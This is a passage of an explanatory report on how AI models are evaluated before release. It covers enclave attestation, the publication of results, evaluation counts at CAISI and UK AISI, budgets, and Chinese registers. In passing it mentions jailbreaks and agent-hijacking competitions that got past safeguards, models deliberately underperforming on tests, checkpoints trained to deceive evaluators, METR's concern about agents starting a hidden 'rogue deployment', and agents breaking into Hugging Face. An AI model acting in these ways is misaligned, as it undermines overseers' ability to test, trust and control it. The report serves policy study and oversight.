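Chips can also have flaws. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by studying patterns in encrypted memory and by giving the processor false information about where data is stored. Manufacturers can fix such flaws, and an evaluator can refuse to use a chip without the latest fix, but neither helps if an attacker finds the flaw first. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because an attacker has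 to break only one of the chips to get the secrets. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes attestation as changing what people have to trust, not removing the need for trust.

Trusting the chip manufacturer instead of the developer can still be worthwhile. An evaluator may have good reason to doubt a developer that benefits from a high score, but no particular reason to doubt the manufacturer. The manufacturer would also risk its reputation with its other customers if it helped someone cheat.

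None of these tools can fix a bad test. South and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a question is ambiguous, the token budget is too small, or the model deliberately performs badly, the enclave will still certify the misleading score.

An enclave may make some tests worse. The pilots used sets of prompts with fairly short answers, but an agent in a hacking test may work for hours with many tools, and an enclave has to restrict the connections that such tools often need. The developer also can't watch for misuse of a reduced-safeguard version if it can't see the prompts. And if the evaluator finds a fault but keeps the questions secret, the developer has less information to help it repair the model. OpenAI could fix the weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra because SecureBio told it what had gone wrong. An evaluator could release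 a few failed examples after the test and write new questions to replace them.

The hardest thing to establish is that the model in the enclave is the one the public will get. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing the model's behaviour can't settle this, because two checkpoints can give similar answers to the same questions. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post that proposes testing at least a week before launch, calls comparing the tested and released models "a nontrivial problem". A hash makes this easier, but only if it covers the weights. Attestation often covers only the software running when the enclave started, and that software could load any model afterwards.

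A correct hash identifies the file that was tested, but it doesn't show whether that file is the model the developer will release. A developer that wanted to mislead an evaluator could supply a checkpoint specially trained to be harmless, and the enclave would accurately certify that this checkpoint had passed. The deception would be discovered only if someone later compared the checkpoint's hash with that of the released model.

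Schnabl and colleagues' second enclave is designed for that comparison, since it serves customers only with the tested weights. South and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: users occasionally challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from the tested weights. If a developer used a different model for 5% of its answers, 100 random challenges would detect this more than 99% of the time.

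With both methods, training the model even slightly more after the test produces a completely different hash, whether the change is trivial or dangerous. A new system prompt or a weaker filter doesn't change the hash of the weights, so the signed statement would have to cover those too. Customers mostly can't make such checks yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon both sell enclaves, but neither offers attestation through the main services where customers use their AI models.

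## How results are published without describing the model

When a test ends, the evaluator has to decide what to tell the public, and often needs the developer's approval. The most open choice is a report that names the model and describes the test well enough for others to repeat parts of it. Readers can check less if the evaluator uses a codename, merges the results with those of other models, or publishes only a comparison. The same is true if it leaves the developer to write a summary, reports to the developer in private, or publishes nothing.

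### Two reports that name the model

In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first results from parallel tests of a model before its release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had gone on sale four weeks before the results were published.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran separate tests of a model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards. Staff first adjusted the prompts and environments using a set of development tasks, then ran the full tests.

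Many of the tests used a simple scaffold that carries out each action the model proposes and adds the result to the next prompt, until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. The report describes the scaffold and its tools in enough detail for an outsider to build something similar. It also gives the exact versions of three public models used for comparison: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

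A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. It did not cover safeguards, and it added the upgraded Sonnet as a fourth comparison model. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark from Stanford University, and stopped each attempt after 100 messages. It counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Security specialists from the NSA and CISA also read the transcripts and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

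The table combines the main o1 hacking results with the Sonnet scores from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary of the first report.

| Model tested | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Sonnet | "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% |
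| Upgraded Sonnet | Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Upgraded Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| Upgraded Sonnet | General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | "Technical non-expert" hacking tasks (UK) | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 46% | 46% |

The institutes gave the number of challenges, so readers can see that some of these gaps mean little. On the American hacking test, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes measure uncertainty by the standard error, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is about 7.4 percentage points, three times the gap between the two models.

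The gap for o1 was larger, at 18 challenges to 14. The strength of this evidence depends on which challenges each model solved. It is stronger if o1 solved the same 14 and four more than if it solved many new ones but failed many of the 14. The American institute published results for each task, so readers can check.

Even these reports have gaps. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on Sonnet. The US institute published its own, which showed that the model did much worse than human experts on most questions but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once it had software tools. Both institutes found that jailbreaks could get past the safeguards they tested, but UK AISI had developed some of its jailbreaks privately, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the testing.

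It's also hard to tell which version of each model US AISI and UK AISI tested. The Sonnet report gives the identifier customers could use to access the released model, but says the institutes tested a pre-deployment version. The o1 report gives no identifier for the model tested. The o1 version lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so staff adapted their programs to help it recover from errors. The institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. A reader can repeat the public tests on the released models, but a different score wouldn't show that the institutes had made a mistake.

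### Five models named after colours

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* refers to the five models tested only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five came from major companies and were already in public use, so there was no unreleased model to protect. The colour names presumably spared the companies a public ranking by a government that depended on them for access.

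The institute described its methods in some detail. It used 83 public hacking challenges meant for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 that it had written and kept private. Each model had three attempts at each challenge. It also asked the models over 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and compared their answers with those of experts who had up to an hour per question and could search the web.

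Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the short software tasks, while Green completed less than 10%. Without a jailbreak, Green gave harmful help most often, complying with up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions. With a simple jailbreak, all four models in that test complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

Each model's colour lets readers follow it from subject to subject, which separate averages wouldn't allow. But customers couldn't tell which colour stood for which model, so they couldn't use the results to choose between models. The institute sent each developer detailed findings about its own model so the company could fix the faults.

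### How to recognise a codenamed model

The date of a test can rule out some candidates. The UK AI Security Institute dated the colour-coded tests to April 2024 and had said that all the models were already public, which excludes anything launched in May. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* reported that Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, immediately guessed that neither GPT-4o nor Google's Project Astra had been among the five models. She was very probably right about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched that May.

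Scores on public tests can narrow the choice further. Anyone can give the remaining candidates the same 83 school challenges and see which score comes closest. Suppose a codenamed model solved 45 of them, and an outsider finds that one candidate solves about 55% of such challenges and another about 35%. If the challenges are independent, the result is more likely to come from the first candidate by a factor of:

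(0.55 / 0.35)^45 × (0.45 / 0.65)^38 ≈ 580

The first part compares the candidates' chances on the 45 challenges the model solved, and the second part does the same for the 38 it failed. If the model had solved 6 of only 12 challenges, the factor would be about 1.7, which would barely help identify the model. A large sample makes a result more useful to readers but also makes the model easier to recognise.

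A codename hides an unreleased model better than a released one, because outsiders can't yet rerun the tests to identify it. But the launch can reveal which model it was. If a government reports in March that a codenamed model scored 45% on a public benchmark, and in April a company launches a model with the same score in its system card, readers can connect the two. They can then link the company to any fault the government described under the codename. Few companies build frontier models, so there are never many candidates.

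Such a match can also mislead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions closed models, unnamed in the text, that had finished the simulated attack The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. AISI had earlier reported 6 of 10 for the later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. But the assessment describes these closed models as publicly released, while Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The two institutes may have used the phrase loosely, or another model may have had the same score.

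An evaluator can make the model harder to recognize by rounding scores, delaying publication or leaving out public benchmarks, but each of these also makes the report less useful to honest readers.

### Pooled results

UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. D'Cruz and colleagues said they wanted to show broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers, and they withheld the details of high-risk tasks. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) gives transparency and better public understanding as reasons for publishing the report.

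The results do show how quickly models have improved. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that take a person over an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed about 42%. Success rates in tests of self-replication skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Readers can compare these trends with other groups' measurements, but they can't check the result for any one model.

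Pooling can also hide the most useful part of a finding. AISI found that of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. This could mean that one company greatly improved its safeguards in half a year, or that one company had always been more careful than another. A customer who wanted the better-protected model would need to know its name.

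METR has used pooling to report on models inside companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into public reports on the industry. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the first of these, the Frontier Risk Report, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thought it plausible that these companies' own AI agents could start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge, and that they might have a motive to do so. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

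Publishing conclusions about the industry as a whole lets METR warn the public about models whose names and abilities may still be secret. But readers can't tell whether all four companies have the problem or only one, so the company with the weakest controls would gain most from being grouped with the others.

Pooled averages don't hide companies' scores from each other very well either. If four companies average 60% and one of them scored 45%, it can calculate that the other three averaged 65%. With only two companies in the pool, each could calculate the other's exact score.

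### Scores relative to something known

A comparison is easiest to check when readers know which models were compared. In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in hacking, and named the two open-weight models it had tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone with enough computing power can download both and test them again.

AISI's trends report compares models with human experts. In biology, models exceeded the experts' score by up to 60%. Because AISI also published the experts' score, 38%, readers can work out that the best model scored about 61%. Without the experts' score, "60% better" could also have meant that the model scored 16% and the experts 10%.

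Developers can describe a model they don't sell by comparing it with models they have announced. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave scores for an internal model it called only "Model 2". On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). The public could learn from these scores that Anthropic had a noticeably better research assistant than the models it had announced.

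Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because the test belongs to Anthropic and they can't use Model 2. The report also covered events only up to 15 July, so Anthropic may have had something better by the time the report was published. Zvi suggests that Anthropic might be keeping the model internal because it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or useful to competitors, and the score is compatible with all of these reasons.

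### Summaries in a system card

When the developer writes the summary, readers may learn only that a test took place. In its June 2024 model card for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic said that UK AISI had tested a "near-final model" and shared the results with the American institute, and that METR had done an initial exploration. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticised the access as probably very shallow, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. The access may have been shallow, but Anthropic may also have left out details because of its agreement with UK AISI. METR published its own report on the model at the end of October, four months after the launch.

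Later system cards contain actual findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as evidence that UK AISI is better at finding vulnerabilities. That may well be true, since UK AISI has far more staff and money. But developers decide what the cards include, and they couldn't include anything CAISI may have found in a classified test.

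The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in May 2024 that companies could make models look better by choosing which evaluations to use, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. A developer's summary can have the same effect if it quotes only one reassuring result out of five, even if the quotation is accurate.

### Private reports and silence

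Many findings go only to the developer. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, by its own count, but its colour-coded results covered only five. A private report can still lead to a fix, as SecureBio's did for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public can't know about the fault or the fix unless the evaluator or the developer discloses them. The evaluator may not be free to do so if its contract gives the developer the right to review publications.

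Results sometimes go unpublished even when the systems tested are already public. In October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Virginia spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise led by NIST. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. According to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration but never released it, apparently because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, NIST withheld the report for political reasons, not to protect an unreleased model.

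### What the missing details would have told readers

The joint reports of 2024 are useful for judging shorter ones, because readers can see what would have changed if the institutes had left out particular details.

Readers can't judge how precise a score is unless they know the number of tasks. A score of 45% has a standard error of about 8 points on 40 tasks and about 2.5 points on 400, so a five-point difference that would mean little on 40 tasks would mean quite a lot on 400.

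The number of attempts matters just as much. When the American institute counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, o1 solved 45% of them. Its average success rate on single attempts was 35%, the same as the best comparison model's score with ten attempts. Someone who saw only the two 35% scores, without the number of attempts behind each, would conclude that o1 was no better than the older model.

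A model's tools can reverse the conclusion of an evaluation, so even a short report needs to mention them. Sonnet did worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it worked alone, but better than them when it could use software. A report that left out the tools could truthfully claim either result. Reports also need to say which safeguards were on.

Readers also need to know how the evaluator marked the answers. For its chemistry and biology questions in 2024, UK AISI used a language model as an automated grader and checked it against human experts with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

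κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two graders agreed and p_e is how often they would have agreed by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Two humans reached 0.8, but the automated grader and a human reached only 0.52, mostly because they disagreed about partly correct answers. The automated grader rarely marked a wrong answer as fully correct, so readers can trust the "correct" figures more than the "partially correct" ones.

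Even a full set of scores may not be enough for agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, said in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that testers used to check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. The agent could have made a huge mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would show.

An evaluator could withhold a model's name and still publish the number of tasks and attempts, the tools, the safeguard settings and the grading method, since most of these details reveal very little about the model. Precise scores on public tests are the main exception because they help outsiders identify the model. When a short report omits all of the evaluation settings, protecting the model is probably not the only reason.

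### How CAISI stopped publishing

In October 2025 CAISI was still publishing detailed comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI had to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It also had to assess American systems, but NIST mentioned no instruction to publish those results.

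The Commerce Department's web page announcing CAISI's new testing agreements, published on 5 May 2026, was gone by the afternoon of 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

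In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The halt was supposed to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Meanwhile, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had been urging officials to preserve the centre's power.

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so readers had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

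On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while one of the leading closed models finished it in 6 of 10. That difference isn't quite significant by the usual standard (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06), but the other results point the same way.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test with 41 real weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models have to turn each weakness into a working attack. The most severe result lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

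To place models on one scale, the institutes used a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model's odds of solving a task increase tenfold with every 400 points on the scale. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. The institutes acknowledged that Kimi K3's position was less certain than the others' because they had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

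Nobody seems to have explained publicly why this report could appear during the halt. The reason may be that it fitted the instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models, that it covered a model already on the market, or that UK AISI had done part of the work.

In August, Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped making its reports public, and the government finished its framework for testing covered models. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

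In Britain, by contrast, AISI put the model's name in the title when it published its results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. It published them on 28 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI began to release the model.

### Security and the public interest

There are good security reasons to keep some results secret. Criminals can learn from a report which model is best at a particular attack and which jailbreak works on it, and a foreign government can learn what American testers can measure and what they miss. A developer may also hand over a more sensitive version of its model if it knows that nothing will be published. UK AISI accepts part of this argument, since it withheld its biology findings in 2024 and still withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks.

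Critics of the American halt reply that the results concern everyone. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions about these models should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". He thinks the administration neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights because it treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. The AP article compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

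The comparison with cars isn't perfect, because a working jailbreak helps someone misuse a model, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone do harm with a car. That justifies withholding the jailbreak, but not the number of tests, their subjects or the overall result. A score on a public benchmark isn't much of a secret once a model is on sale, because customers can measure it themselves.

The Kimi K3 report also makes it harder to defend publishing nothing. The institutes reported, while the model was available, that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. If the government could publish that about a Chinese model, it could presumably publish something comparable about an American one after the developer had fixed the fault. A set delay after launch would protect the developer's plans and allow time for repairs.

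### The tests that never appear

If a publication delay is counted from a model's launch, it sets no date for publishing results on a model that never launches. Developers publish system cards with released models, and outside evaluators tend to publish at the same time or later. METR lists 15 of its evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and every model named in the list eventually became available to the public. Many charts in UK AISI's trends report arrange models by release date, so a model that was never released has no obvious place on them.

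Publishing reports only on released models can make models look safer than they are. Suppose evaluators test 20 models and find a serious fault in eight. The developers shelve five of the faulty models and release the other 15, and the evaluators publish reports on those 15. Readers see serious faults in three of 15 models, or 20%, although the rate among all 20 was 40%. They also underestimate what testing achieves, because the reports omit the five models that developers shelved after a bad result.

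The size of this bias is unknown, since companies also shelve models that cost too much or sell badly. Evaluators may create the opposite bias by writing more about models that attacked something, because those are more newsworthy than models that behaved well.

Some information about unlaunched models is published deliberately, such as METR's pooled report and Anthropic's figures for Model 2. The public learned about OpenAI's research prototype because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and about GPT-6.1 Astra's problems because OpenAI had planned a launch and then cancelled it. The public would probably never learn about a model that failed its tests without causing an incident or being announced.

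Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they know the results. Evaluators could register each test in a numbered entry that gives only its subject and starting date, and later add the results or the reason for withholding them. Even such an entry might reveal that a company had a new model, so the registry could publish entries in batches after a delay of some months.

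## How many evaluations have been completed

There is no register of tests, so outsiders have to rely on testers' own totals. The best-known total is CAISI's. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased".

### What "more than 40" could mean

The word "such" refers to the previous sentence, which says that CAISI's agreements allow it to evaluate models before they are publicly available, "as well as post-deployment assessment and other research". The 40 tests could therefore all have taken place before release, or the total could also include tests of models already released and perhaps some research. The wording slightly favours the first reading, because the previous sentence uses "evaluation" only for tests before release. But an official summarising two years of work may not have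 chosen the words so carefully.

NIST didn't say how many models were unreleased. The plural implies at least two, and "remain" means they were still unreleased on the day of the announcement. They wouldn't include models that CAISI tested early but that had gone on sale by then.

CAISI is unlikely to have tested 40 different models before release. Until that day, the only developers publicly known to have agreements with CAISI were OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed about 20 months earlier. To reach 40, each would have had to supply a new model every month. That is possible, since both also release small and specialised versions, but the total is easier to explain if CAISI counted some models more than once or included released ones. A third developer may also have taken part earlier. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (an MOU is a memorandum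 of understanding, and the GSA is the government's purchasing agency), but it's unclear whether all three are with developers.

The same presentation describes four kinds of testing at CAISI: automated tests of general ability in software, reasoning and mathematics; work with other agencies on hacking, chemistry and biology; "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models; and tests of how well AI agents resist attacks. A largely automated run and a study with experts from several agencies could each count as one evaluation. The rapid-fire evaluations may not count at all, because NIST's sentence is about work under agreements with developers.

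Tom's Hardware reported the figure as "more than 40 model assessments", which a reader could easily take to mean 40 models.

CAISI doesn't seem to have announced a newer total, and in June it had to stop publishing its assessments. It continued testing, so the number is certainly higher now. According to Transformer, for example, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export control directive took the model offline that month.

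### The other totals

UK AISI counts the models it tests. It tested 16 in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament in October 2025, put the total since November 2023 at over 30. That total isn't a count of pre-release tests, because the institute tests models both before and after deployment. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, gave the same figure that December in *Our 2025 year in review*.

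On 28 April 2026, Narayan (2026) still gave Parliament the figure "over 30". The institute had kept working over the previous six months, so the figure is best read as a minimum that nobody had updated. Since then the institute has tested, or begun to test, at least eight newer models: Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the earlier total was right, the current one should be close to or above 40.

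METR lists 15 evaluation reports, but the number of models it has evaluated may differ because one report can cover more than one model. Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are public, but it has probably done more, so only a partial count is possible.

| Body | Date | Figure | Unit counted | Public by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 5 May 2026 | More than 40 | "Evaluations", not defined | At least 6 systems |
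| UK AISI | December 2025 | More than 30 | Models, before or after release | At least 5 tested before release |
| METR | September 2026 | 15 | Reports on its website | All |
| Apollo Research | December 2026 | At least 4 (partial count) | Models | 4 |

The five named models that the British institute evaluated are the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgraded version, o1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5. The institute published full reports on only the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

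### The 22 anonymised models

Raconteur, a business publication, gives a different British figure. It reports that AISI has evaluated 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours found. If this were right, the institute would have a very large number of unpublished tests.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports all three numbers, but they come from a public competition that Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents whose names they didn't know, trying to make them do any of 44 forbidden things, such as leaking a patient's medical records. The tools and records were simulated.

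UK AISI was the competition's main sponsor, helped calibrate the automated judging and decided all appeals by hand, according to Gray Swan (2025). Some of the paper's authors also worked there. The US institute was a co-judge. But members of the public carried out the attacks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the prizes. Beaumont lists the competition separately from the "more than 30" models, which suggests that UK AISI doesn't include it in that total.

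Several of the 22 models were unreleased at the time, so the competition did involve some pre-release testing. Gray Swan later named 15 of the 22 and kept seven anonymous at the developers' request. The total slightly overstates the number of distinct models. The 15 names cover 13 models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is listed both with and without extended reasoning, and o3-mini is listed at two levels of effort.

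Many of the 62,000 successes also repeat the same faults, although Beaumont calls them all "vulnerabilities". With 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviours, there were at most 968 combinations to break, and each was broken about 64 times on average. The top five participants tied at 924 "unique breaks", which is exactly 21 × 44. Apparently a unique break meant one behaviour on one model, and these five had broken nearly every combination.

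CAISI worked on a similar project with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers. They analysed a competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, according to NIST. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI includes this work in its count of 40 evaluations, but it could count as "other research" on the wider reading of "such evaluations".

### Why the totals can't be added

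Suppose a developer gives an institute three checkpoints of one model, and the institute tests each for hacking, biology, chemistry and software skills. The institute could count this as one evaluation, as three (one per checkpoint) or as 12 (one per skill for each checkpoint). If it also tests each checkpoint with and without safeguards, it could count 24. At 12 evaluations per model, CAISI could have reached 41 with only four models. The public list has more than four, so CAISI can't have counted all of them this way, but it may have counted some.

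AISI calls the British test that went wrong in July 2026 "a single evaluation", although it covered seven models and 122 runs. Such a test would add one to an institute's count of evaluations but up to seven to its count of models tested, depending on how many of them it had tested before.

Adding the American and British totals would also count some models twice. The number of different models that the two have tested is:

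US models + UK models − models tested by both

Even if CAISI's figure meant 41 models and the British figure 31, the combined number could be anywhere from 41 to 70. It would be 41 if CAISI tested every model that the British institute did, and 70 if they overlapped only on the upgraded Sonnet and o1, which both are known to have tested by then. They have since tested Kimi K3 together as well.

FedScoop reported that Scale AI ran 30 models on its chemistry benchmark. That is similar to UK AISI's total, but the counts don't show how thoroughly each organization examined the models. Scale gave each model a single set of questions, while UK AISI might spend weeks on one model.

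### CAISI's evaluations that are public by name

| Published | System | When CAISI tested it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | Before release |
| 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then attacks on the released version in July |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | After release |
| 2026, after the announcement | GLM-5.2 | After release |
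| July 2026, after the announcement | Kimi K3 | After launch, before the weights were public |

Six of these systems had been publicly named when CAISI announced its total, and CAISI had early access to three of them. The list may be incomplete because developers sometimes mention government tests in passing in their system cards.

Other ways of counting give larger numbers. The reports on Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek also contain results for seven other models used for comparison, which makes 13 different models. Counting each model once for every report it appears in gives 17. These counts are all well below 40, so most of CAISI's work must be missing from the public list.

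Several of the centre's roughly 35 unpublished evaluations may concern the same model, or models that anyone can now buy, so it may have examined fewer than 35 secret models. The gap between completed and published evaluations isn't evidence of bad results. NIST's March presentation describes "confidential sharing of evaluation results" as a normal part of the agreements, and the original agreements made no provision for publishing anything. The White House's order to stop publishing came a month after the announcement, so it can't explain the gap.

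Because of the gap, outsiders can't check the total or tell how many of the tests found a fault, how long they took, or whether the developers fixed anything. The public record is also getting old. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited CAISI's DeepSeek report of 30 September 2025 when he wrote in June about the need for government and industry to evaluate frontier AI.

### Money and people

The American centre, CAISI, has reported more completed evaluations than the British institute, UK AISI, although it has far less money. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, which would put the British budget at roughly $80 million. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million.

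The American figures differ mainly because of a loan. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money, says the centre received up to $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year, plus a $10 million loan from a government technology fund spread over two years. The Associated Press seems to leave the loan out, and the other two include half of it.

Sources also differ slightly about the administration's request for 2027. IFP puts it at $27 million, while a budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million. Congress doesn't have to grant either amount, and the Associated Press was still reporting $10 million in November 2026, a month into the new fiscal year.

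Staff numbers are harder to find. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, but gives no headcount for either. For a rough guess, IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing or contractors. CAISI could have more people than that, because junior staff cost less and other agencies lend it their experts.

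IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Monitoring the field and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million of that before overheads, which is nearly CAISI's entire current budget. IFP is arguing for more funding, but its total is close to what Britain spends.

CAISI, the American center, has a much smaller budget per test than the British institute, but that doesn't show it is more efficient. The British institute also funds outside research and builds software that other testers use, while CAISI writes standards and gets help from the NSA and other agencies. The two test totals also cover different periods. The difference is, if anything, another reason to think that a CAISI "evaluation" is often smaller than a full British test of a model.

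### China's registers

China publishes much larger numbers. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. Local offices had registered another 105 applications that used a model already on file, and both numbers have grown since.

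carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, links these checks with CAISI's agreements of May 2026. Both do come before public launch, but they have little else in common. Filing is compulsory in China, and CAISI's tests are voluntary. The Chinese unit is a service, so two chatbots built on the same model can appear as two entries, and most of them are nowhere near the frontier.

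The Chinese assessment also mainly covers what a service tells its users. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions on subjects such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and privacy. It then tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company can do this itself or hire someone, and the authorities may run their own checks. A service could pass without anyone testing whether its model can take over a computer network, the kind of ability CAISI and UK AISI spend weeks evaluating.

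The Chinese registers have an advantage over the Western totals because they name the services and the companies behind them. Users can look up whether a chatbot has been through the process, which isn't possible for the models among CAISI's 40.

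## What a pre-release result can change, and who can check it

Neither CAISI's total nor the Chinese registers show whether a test changed anything. When an outside tester finds a fault in an unreleased model, it usually tells the developer first, in a private report. The developer's engineers try to reproduce and fix the fault, and sometimes they let the tester try again. The developer then usually decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Transformer points out that no American company is legally required to act on what CAISI tells it.

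### From a finding to a repair

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults that government testers had found in their systems. The quickest repair was to ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's attack could have let someone remotely control the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed both flaws behind the attack within one business day. But CAISI attacked the agent after its release, so the case is better evidence of how fast a company can act on a clear report than of what pre-release testing achieves.

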